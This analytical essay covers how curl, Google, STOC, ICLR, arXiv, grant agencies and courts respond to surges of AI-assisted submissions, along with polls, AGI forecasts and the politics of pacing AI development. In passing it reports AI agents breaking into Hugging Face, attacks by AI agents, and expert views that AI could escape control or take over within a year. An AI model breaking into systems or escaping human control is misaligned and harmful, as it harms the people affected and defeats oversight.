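When curl returned to HackerOne in March 2026, without paying rewards, reports came in faster than ever but were much better. Ending the payments may have deterred people who were guessing, but AI models had also improved, so we can't tell how much the policy change helped. Stenberg writes in *ignore the slop* (2026) that invented reports have practically disappeared since spring, although every recent report involved AI to some extent.

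In his talk *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), Stenberg said that each report takes hours to days to assess, and that higher-quality reports take longer. The project received about ten a day during one stretch in October, according to his newsletter *[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026*. If each took five hours, they would require 50 hours of work a day from a security team that had seven members in 2025.

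If AI had stopped improving in 2025, curl would still have been flooded with reports, but mostly with junk it could safely reject. Stronger models brought a flood of reports that it can't ignore without leaving users exposed. Garfinkel and Dafoe's model of software flaws assumes that a flaw stops mattering once the defender finds it, but curl doesn't have enough people to check and fix the flaws that others have found.

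The curl project's latest remedy, which Stenberg explains in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026), is to handle security flaws in public unless their severity is "high" or "critical". More people can then help, but attackers can read about a flaw before users have the fix. Stenberg regrets this but sees no way to avoid it, and he accepts it for the lesser flaws because they are at least not terrible. The team could quickly rate over 90% of reports in recent years below "high". The project also limits each contributor to two open code changes at a time, whether or not they use AI.

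Google has a similar programme for its own open-source software. In March 2026 it began requiring stronger proof from people reporting bugs, according to CSO Online's *Stop using AI to submit bug reports, says Google* (2026). But from 1 October the programme stopped accepting reports of flaws in the products themselves. In *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*, Markovic (2026) quotes Google as blaming automated submissions, "the vast majority of which are not valid".

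We can't tell from that statement whether Google's reports got worse or just more numerous without knowing its earlier rate of unconfirmed reports. At curl, about 85% of reports were not confirmed as security flaws even before AI, and roughly the same share is not confirmed now, when Stenberg considers the quality high.

Google still pays people who improve the security of its open-source code, which takes more work than sending a report. But researchers who are good at finding flaws but not at fixing them have lost a source of income, at least until Google reviews the pause in early 2027. Curl's payments had averaged $1,220 per confirmed flaw, a significant sum in many countries. The Internet Bug Bounty, which had funded them, has also paused new reports, according to SecurityWeek.

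### Conference papers

The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading computer science conference, received about 800 submissions for each of its 2025 and 2026 editions. Its organisers thought 1,200 to 1,600 was a reasonable forecast for 2027, but STOC's public list shows 1,665.

Submissions also rose by 50% at SODA and 66% at ITCS, two other theory conferences, and tripled from 20,000 to 60,000 at ICLR, a large machine-learning conference. Because these rises were simultaneous, they are unlikely to have a local explanation, such as an attractive host city. But ICLR's organisers point out that much of the growth in machine-learning research came before AI could do much of the work. Authors may also send a rejected paper to the next conference, so some papers count more than once.

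STOC's organisers are worried about bad papers, but they also write that AI makes it much easier to solve important open problems without understanding them. Some of the extra papers may therefore contain real advances that their authors can't answer questions about.

There is a little evidence that some authors cannot explain the work they submit. An editor at the journal TMLR asked to discuss ten submissions with their authors, and most of the authors could not answer basic or technical questions about their work. But the journal was already about to reject all ten without review, so these cases are weak evidence about typical authors.

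Nihar Shah's *Self-confessed Fabrications and Rise of TBDs* (2026) lists 20 unfinished ICLR submissions with blank results or notes to replace invented figures with real ones. That is one in 3,000 submissions, though his search may have missed others. Shah cautions that the notes don't prove that anyone used AI or meant to deceive.

ICLR has better data on the papers it is trying to limit. In about 20% of its 2026 submissions, no author was qualified to review for the conference. The organisers rejected a quarter of these without full review and accepted the rest at about half the rate of papers by programme committee members. They still describe many papers in the group as excellent. If there were 20,000 submissions, the group would contain 4,000 papers, of which 3,000 would reach full review. If the committee members' acceptance rate were 30%, banning the group would have excluded about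 450 papers good enough to accept.

ICLR instead allows each author one such paper. This favours people with connections, since a newcomer can avoid the limit by adding a qualified co-author, and the organisers admit that it may tempt senior researchers to lend their names to work they didn't do. The limit also restricts established scientists from other fields and students with several good papers waiting. A second rule allows no author more than 20 papers, but fewer than 0.2% of authors submitted more than that the year before, so it can't have much effect on the total.

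STOC limits each author to five papers, but this doesn't prevent a flood of submissions from a thousand newcomers who send one each. Its more original rule requires a human author to explain the work on camera in a video of 20 to 30 minutes, though AI is allowed to help with the slides. This restores some of the effort that AI removed and makes it harder to submit a paper that none of its authors understand.

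The video requirement also has drawbacks. At 25 minutes each, 1,665 videos would take almost 700 hours to watch. Reviewers don't have to watch them, but STOC lets them reject a paper solely because the talk is poor. That could hurt nervous speakers or people presenting in a second language, and these are some of the people AI helps most with writing. Authors can ask for an exception, according to STOC's call for papers.

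### Preprints and grants

Researchers use the public archive arXiv to share papers before peer review. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) reports that arXiv received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. It also received almost 9,000 support requests in that last month. Submissions grew by an average of about 10% a year over the first eight years and 40% a year over the last two. At the earlier rate, arXiv would have received about 24,700 submissions in September 2026, nearly 16,000 fewer than it did.

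Submissions in arXiv's artificial intelligence category grew more than sixfold in two years while other categories roughly doubled, 闻乐 (2026) reports. AI probably explains a large part of that difference. Researchers in that field may use AI more than others do, but the field has also attracted many new people and a lot of money. The archive's staff complain of "thin" papers with little in them and "salami" papers that slice one study into several. Scientists split up their studies long before AI, but each paper used to take longer to write.

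Since 1 October, arXiv has limited each person to two submissions a month, including rejected ones. It received about 42,000 papers that month, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). Most of the increase from September came from October's extra day, as the daily rate rose only from about 1,345 to 1,355. One month of data isn't enough to tell whether the cap slowed the growth.

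The cap applies only to the person who uploads a paper, so large teams can take turns, as the blogger telescoper (2026) points out, but someone who works alone can't. Remedies can also conflict. STOC's original rules required authors to post every paper on arXiv before the deadline, which would have been difficult for a lone author with five papers. Under its later rules, the organisers post the papers themselves.

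The biologist Prachee Avasthi (2026) objects that arXiv's cap on submissions limits the pace of published science to what its volunteers have time to check. A scientist with AI and an automated laboratory may get from a question to a result in days. This is a fair criticism of a permanent cap, but arXiv calls the rule a stopgap while it improves its moderation. Until then, more submissions than moderators can check would cause delays, which also hurt careful authors who submit one paper a year.

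Grant agencies have an additional problem, because their budgets don't grow with the number of applications. If an agency funds 10,000 projects from 50,000 applications, doubling the applications cuts the success rate from one in five to one in ten. An applicant then needs six or seven attempts, instead of three, for a roughly even chance of at least one grant. This gives applicants a reason to send more, which lowers the odds further for everyone.

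The US National Institutes of Health announced in July 2025 that each lead researcher may submit at most six grant applications a year, and that it won't consider applications substantially developed by AI. It said one researcher had submitted more than 40 in a single round, but relatively few people averaged more than six a year. The limit therefore stops extreme cases but does little about thousands of people who each send one more than before. It can also restrict a productive scientist who leads several honest collaborations. The ban on AI-developed applications is harder to enforce than the limit, as curl's experience with declarations suggests.

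### Courts and people once shut out

A rise in court cases or complaints is harder to trace to AI. Ordinary filing statistics don't record how documents were written, so they can't distinguish an increase caused by AI from one caused by more evictions or a new law. Invented citations in lawyers' filings show that AI-written documents reach judges, but not that people are bringing more cases. A court could ask people whether they used AI, and compare how many claims survived an early hearing before and after the tools became common.

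More claims may also be a good thing. Suppose 1,000 tenants a year have a valid claim for an unreturned deposit, but only 100 sue because the rest can't afford a lawyer or are put off by the forms. If AI raises the number who sue to 500, the court has five times the work, but the additional cases are valid claims that it exists to hear. Without AI, those 400 tenants would have lost their deposits, and court statistics wouldn't have shown it. A benefits office that suddenly receives more appeals may likewise be hearing from people with valid claims who wouldn't have appealed before.

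Caps suit courts badly because a tenant who has used up a quota may lose a home, whereas a scientist can hold a third paper until next month. A fee would discourage careless claims, but the $50 that some people earn in an hour is what others spend on food in a week. Courts can waive fees for the poor, although someone has to check those requests too. Stenberg considered charging people to report software flaws but decided against it, partly because a fee would keep out some people who had found real ones.

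Institutions can also help people submit better work. In September 2026, ICLR and Google gave authors free, private AI feedback before the submission deadline. *Making Google’s Paper Assistant Tool (PAT) available to ICLR submitters* (Andreas, Van den Broeck and colleagues, 2026) describes the aim as giving all authors equal access to such tools. After an earlier trial at another conference, 35% of the authors with theoretical results who answered a survey said the tool had found significant gaps that took more than an hour to fix. They could fix these gaps before reviewers had to find them. Satisfied users may have been more likely to answer the survey.

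Institutions can also use AI to check submissions. TMLR now gives every submission one AI review, limited to whether the work is sound, alongside the human reviews. STOC lets reviewers use AI but expects them to make their own judgements. This could narrow the gap between the effort of writing a paper and the effort of checking it, but if author and reviewer rely on similar models, both may miss the same mistake. ICLR's organisers distinguish between whether a paper is correct and whether it matters. AI may soon do most of the work of checking correctness, but a conference with room for 300 talks would still have to choose among 3,000 correct papers.

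## Surveys, forecasts and the political dispute over the pace of AI

Conferences can cap submissions, but the speed of AI development is up to companies and governments. Governments respond partly to what voters believe about AI, so surveys matter even when those beliefs are mistaken. Surveys can't measure the size of a risk, though. An outcome that 64% of people fear isn't necessarily 64% likely, and a danger nobody has heard of would hardly appear in a poll.

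### Fears about jobs, misuse and loss of control

Anthropic (2026) polled nearly 52,000 Americans in November and December 2025 and found that job loss was the most common fear in every state. According to 新智元's *Anthropic 5.2万人调查大曝光！美国人对AI已达成共识* (2026), respondents chose the harms that worried them from a list of 20. Job loss worried 64%, dependence on AI for thinking 56%, and misleading information 52%. Criminal use and mass surveillance came next, far ahead of AI acting on its own. Respondents therefore worried more about disruption and misuse than about accidents like the one in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, but the poll took place about seven months before that accident.

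In the same poll, 48% named curing diseases as a hope. The results don't show that people fear AI more than they hope for anything from it, because respondents could mark every harm but choose only three hopes from a list of 17.

The poll also found that 71% wanted AI regulated and only 15% trusted AI companies to manage what they build. The first figure suits Anthropic, which has campaigned for regulation, but the second reflects poorly on AI companies, including Anthropic.

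Cross (2026) reports in *Young Adults' AI Job Anxiety Peaks, June 2026 Pew Survey* that 73% of Americans under 30 expect AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next two decades, up from 61% in 2024. Adults aged 30 to 64 were about as likely to expect fewer jobs, even though the American payroll records show that employment in jobs exposed to AI has weakened for workers in their early twenties but not for older workers. Both age groups could be right, because the survey question covers twenty years, while the payroll records cover less than four years since ChatGPT appeared.

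*Americans expect a jobless AI boom* (Berkowitz, 2026) describes an online poll of more than 7,300 adults in October 2026. The net score, positive answers minus negative ones, was +10 on whether AI will speed up economic growth and −30.4 on whether it will create more jobs. Net support for AI development was also negative. Net scores don't show how many people had no strong view, which would matter a great deal to a politician. A score of about −30 could mean that 35% of people were positive and 65% negative, or that 10% were positive, 40% negative and half had no strong view.

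Berkowitz also cites an August survey in which more than a quarter of young adults said that they had lost a job to AI or knew someone who had. The share could be that high even if few of them had lost jobs themselves. If one in 100 young adults had lost a job to AI, and every young adult knew 30 others, about 27% would say yes.

Other survey questions don't mention AI. Brown and Rothschild (2026), in *Concern about finding a job is spiking*, report on a survey of 5,062 adults from late September and early October about how concerned they were that people who want work can't find it. The share who were very concerned was 27% in July 2022 and has recently risen sharply. Brown and Rothschild suggest that fear of AI may be one reason, but a slow job market would also raise concern.

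In Anthropic's *What 81,000 people told us about the economics of AI* (2026), the Claude users who reported the largest gains in speed were also more worried about losing their jobs. Because the survey covered only Claude users, it can compare them with one another but can't show how worried the whole country is. The concern also extends beyond income. Imagining the Digital Future Center's *The Meaning of Work in the AI Age* (2026), based on a survey of US adults, reports a fear that AI will erode the meaning of work.

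Wording matters especially in poll questions about the pace of AI. The same person might agree both that AI development should slow down and that the United States must stay ahead of China. A campaign on either side could commission a poll with the question it prefers and truthfully report a majority.

### What Anthropic's staff expect

People who build AI expect it to improve much faster than the public does. In August 2026, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues asked US adults and Anthropic employees mostly the same questions (*The AI expectations gap*, 2026). 박정환 (*2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구*, 2026) summarises the full report, which covers 10,980 adults and 1,334 employees.

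| Belief or estimate | US adults | Anthropic staff |
|---|---|---|
| AI will be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 39% | 91% |
| AI will be able to do at least 80% of my current work by 2030 | 5% of workers | Over half |
| Average share of own working time that AI could cover by 2030 | 28% of workers' time | 75% |
| A task takes a quarter of the time or less with AI | 26% of those who use AI at work | 59% |
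| US economic growth in 2030, calculated from the median person's answers | 5.4% | 17.1% |

The researchers put each person's answers into Anthropic's economic model and calculated the growth they implied. The 17.1% figure in the last row therefore depends on the model as well as on the answers.

The two groups largely agreed about what AI can already do. In both, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong. Sacher and colleagues therefore think the groups disagree about what AI will be able to do and how much time it saves, rather than about how the labour market works. If so, a voter who came to share the staff's view of AI's progress would probably also expect more unemployment.

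Anthropic's staff use the newest models every day, so they may know something the public doesn't. But people who expect AI to change the world are more likely to apply to work there, and many of the staff do work that AI does best, such as programming. Even if AI lets a programmer finish a task in a quarter of the time, that is weak evidence of how much it will help a nurse.

The survey's design also affects the numbers. Between 12% and 21% of the adults answered "don't know", depending on the question, and the researchers left them out. Counting them lowers the share who expected a Nobel-level discovery from 39% to between 31% and 34%. Staff could skip questions but had no "don't know" option. The adults came from an opt-in online panel, which excludes anyone who doesn't use the internet. Opinions can also change quickly. When the pollsters repeated the survey with 7,613 adults in September,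 the share expecting a Nobel-level discovery had risen from 39% to 44%.

### Young mathematicians

Few professions have had to adjust to AI as quickly as mathematics. Etingof and Gerovitch write in *Mathematics of the Future* (2026) that language models became able to do mathematical research that year and can now produce a decent result within an hour. Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, three graduate students at MIT, surveyed 268 graduate students and postdoctoral researchers at nearly 60 institutions, most of them American, for *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math* (October 2026).

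In a survey of young mathematicians, 69.9% said their chance of staying in academic mathematics had fallen over the previous couple of months, according to Radar Digital's *AI makes 70% of young mathematicians rethink career* (2026). Only 9% said it had risen, according to Romero's *AI Won't Kill Math But Empty Classrooms Will* (2026). About 76% thought AI would make it harder to get a post that could become permanent, and 77% felt less motivated to do research.

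DeepTech's *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研* (2026) reports on a survey of MIT's mathematics department. More than half of the respondents who rated AI tools disliked using them for research, yet about 17% of respondents spent $200 a month on the most expensive ChatGPT subscription, mostly because they were afraid of falling behind. This resembles the race between AI companies on a small scale, because a student who cancels alone may lose ground to the others.

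Some respondents had also stopped talking about unfinished work, in case a colleague gave the problem to an AI model. One described a visitor who heard about the group's unsolved problem and then presented an AI-generated proof. Mathematicians learn a lot from discussing problems they haven't solved, and they could stop doing so even if the models never improved again.

The 70% figure has two weaknesses. First, it counts someone whose chance of staying fell from 80% to 79% the same as someone whose chance fell to 10%. Second, although 81% had considered changing their plans, fewer than one in ten had decided to. Romero, who calls the result a sign of a dying field, accepts that it may not predict what people will do.

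The other weakness is that the respondents volunteered. The survey began as a questionnaire within one department, for a letter about the problems AI was causing, and then spread to other universities. Worried students had more reason to answer. If 300 of 1,000 students had become less likely to stay, and 60% of them answered compared with 11% of the others, the survey would show 70% instead of the true 30%. The published survey states that its sample isn't representative. On the other hand, almost everyone answered before OpenAI released hundreds of AI-generated results on 6 October, and the survey came out before the proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November, so the mood may have worsened since.

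Etingof and Gerovitch argue that mathematicians would have to change how they work "even if AI progress stopped today". They want universities to judge people less by their papers and more by talks, discussions, oral examinations and mentoring. This would help hiring committees identify candidates who understand their own work, but it wouldn't create more jobs for them.

### Forecasts for 2027 and 2050

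The most prominent expert forecasts seem to be more than twenty years apart. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives a median date of 2050 for artificial general intelligence (AGI), while the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, expects AI to replace the best human AI researchers in 2027.

Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the institute surveyed AI experts, members of the public, and "superforecasters", who have a record of unusually accurate predictions. It defined AGI as a system that is on sale, costs no more than five times as much as human labour, and outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. It asked how likely it was that most of its panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists, and in which year they would probably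 agree if they did.

The median expert put the chance that it ever happens at 80%. If it does happen, the experts' median year was 2050 and their 25% point was 2039. Multiplying these probabilities gives about a 20% chance by 2039 and 40% by 2050, although multiplying medians is approximate. The superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) present the AI Futures Project's forecast of when a company would rather rely entirely on automated AI researchers than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. This could happen well before AI can do every office job, so part of the gap between this forecast and the panel's comes from the definitions. But they also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028, and different definitions can't reconcile that with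 the panel's 20% by 2039.

The dates of the forecasts also matter, because the panel answered about six months before METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving twice as fast as before. METR thought AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. The AI Futures Project relied heavily on METR's estimate of the speedup, which was uncertain. METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times.

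The AI Futures Project's own forecasts have moved in both directions. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) calculated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that progress on measurable quantities was at about 65% of the pace in the group's scenario, *AI 2027*. They later raised this figure to 75%. The project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved one forecaster's median date for fully automated programming from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their forecasts had barely changed, but three months later they shortened their timelines sharply. It is sensible to revise forecasts often when evidence arrives quickly, but a government can't rewrite its plans every quarter.

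The institute's panel may be too cautious about the near future. It expected the best model to have an 80% success rate, by the end of 2026, on software tasks that take a human expert three to four hours. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR announced a model that could do tasks of 3 hours and 6 minutes. Superforecasters have proved their skill mostly on questions settled within a few years, and they have no comparable record on what will happen by 2047.

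The wording of a question can confuse even specialists. According to a discussion of *Introducing LEAP*, an earlier report from the same panel, the Forecasting Research Institute misinterpreted a question about what the panel would later conclude. The error has since been corrected. Predicting what share of a panel will choose an answer is different from estimating the chance that the answer is right. A forecaster might be certain that 30% of colleagues will say progress was rapid, and also certain that those colleagues will be wrong.

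Reactions to the November forecasts varied widely. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months, and it also has a section on the many sceptics. For a politician, the useful conclusion may be that well-informed people disagree by decades, so a policy that works only if one of them is right is a gamble.

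### Data centres, elections and open letters

Public unease about AI has had its clearest practical effect on data centre construction. In Berkowitz's October index, opinion on new data centres was more negative than positive. Data Center Watch, a project that tracks local opposition in the United States, found that such opposition blocked or delayed $64 billion of projects between May 2024 and March 2025, and another $98 billion over the following three months. These totals combine cancelled and delayed projects, and a company turned away by one county may build in a neighbouring one.

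Residents may oppose a data centre because of noise, water use or higher electricity bills without opposing AI, and may still use ChatGPT every day. Local vetoes could slow AI development if enough places used them, but they would block data centres that run hospital scheduling software as well as those that train dangerous models.

AI companies and their investors have spent heavily on the 2026 US elections. Leading the Future, a political fund whose backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million to support candidates who favour light regulation. In February 2026, Anthropic announced that it was giving $20 million to Public First Action, which supports stronger safeguards. The spending shows how much the donors think is at stake, but it isn't evidence that voters chose candidates because of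 AI. Someone who tells a pollster they worry about AI may still vote on rent or petrol prices.

Specialists have tried to influence the debate with open letters. Economists published one on economic disruption in July 2026, and later that month more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed another, *Pacing the Frontier*. Signatures can show that a worry is respectable within a profession, but not how common it is, because nobody publishes the names of those who declined to sign.

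### Slowing development or speeding up adaptation

*Pacing the Frontier* asks the US government to support an international effort to build tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The signers are concerned about AI that helps to build its successors. International coordination matters because a company or country that slows down alone may fall behind. ABC News' *What are the top threats posed by AI* (2026) reported that Anthropic's Dario Amodei, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Elon Musk all issued warnings in September, after a safety researcher's resignation and the disclosure of several attacks by AI agents. The analysts ABC News interviewed disagreed about whether AI could escape human control. Krystal Jackson of the Institute for Security and Technology worried that the next swarm of agents might attack hospitals, while Sauvik Das of Carnegie Mellon University thought human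 extinction received more attention than its likelihood justified.

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) proposes legislation that would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the leading companies, and let the government block risky training. A company would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

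How much the delay slows a company depends on what the company would otherwise do. If it produces a much stronger model every six months, a full 90-day delay would lengthen the cycle to nine months and cut the pace by a third. If it already spends two of those months on testing, or can keep working with its older models, the delay would slow it much less. Ninety days is also short compared with the years that offices and courts may need to adapt.

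David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The term means that an industry's established companies shape the rules for their own benefit. The concern is reasonable, because a safety assessment that costs $10 million would be a trivial expense for Anthropic but could ruin a start-up with $20 million in the bank. Lawmakers could reduce the problem by applying the rules only to the most powerful models. The charge is about who gains from the rules, so even if it were entirely correct, the danger could still be serious and the companies could still sincerely fear it.

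Altman argues that society should accept some harm so that many people can use AI. In criminal law terms, he is claiming that the risk is justified, like the surgeon's. The argument is most convincing for harms that society can notice, limit and repair. But the surgeon's patient agrees to the risk and gets the benefit, while the victim of a cloned-voice scam may never have used AI. The argument is weakest for rare disasters, because small productivity gains for a million users can't make up for one engineered pandemic. Altman is the argument's best-known supporter, but his warning in September suggests that he too sees some limit to it.

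In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) argue that society should invest in adapting to AI capabilities that will spread anyway. They argue that controlling who can develop or use a capability becomes harder as more developers acquire it, and that such controls also block beneficial uses. They divide the possible measures into those that avoid a harmful use, defend against it, or remedy the damage. With cloned-voice scams, for example, prosecution could deter some criminals, banks could hold unusual transfers overnight, and a compensation fund could repay victims, all without a halt in AI progress or an agreement with China.

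| Position | What it would mainly reduce | What it would leave alone |
|---|---|---|
| *Pacing the Frontier* | Reckless racing to automate AI research | Misuse and disruption from existing models |
| Amodei's legislation | Reckless or negligent training of the strongest models, and accidents with them | Scams, job losses and floods of submissions that existing AI can cause |
| Sacks's opposition | Rules that protect large companies from competition | Recklessness by companies of any size |
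| Altman's broad access | Concentration of AI in a few hands, and unfamiliarity with it | Malicious use, which it could increase |
| Bernardi and colleagues' adaptation | Misuse and social disruption at a given level of capability | The incentive to race, and attacks too fast or severe for any defence |

Slowing AI and adapting to it are partly interchangeable. The hypothetical licensing office, whose applications grew faster than its capacity, could have kept up if slower AI progress had reduced the growth in applications, or if the office had expanded as fast as applications grew. The second option doesn't depend on rival companies keeping an agreement, but somebody has to pay for it every year. If the government gave the office an extra 90 days, the time would help little unless the office used it to hire clerks.
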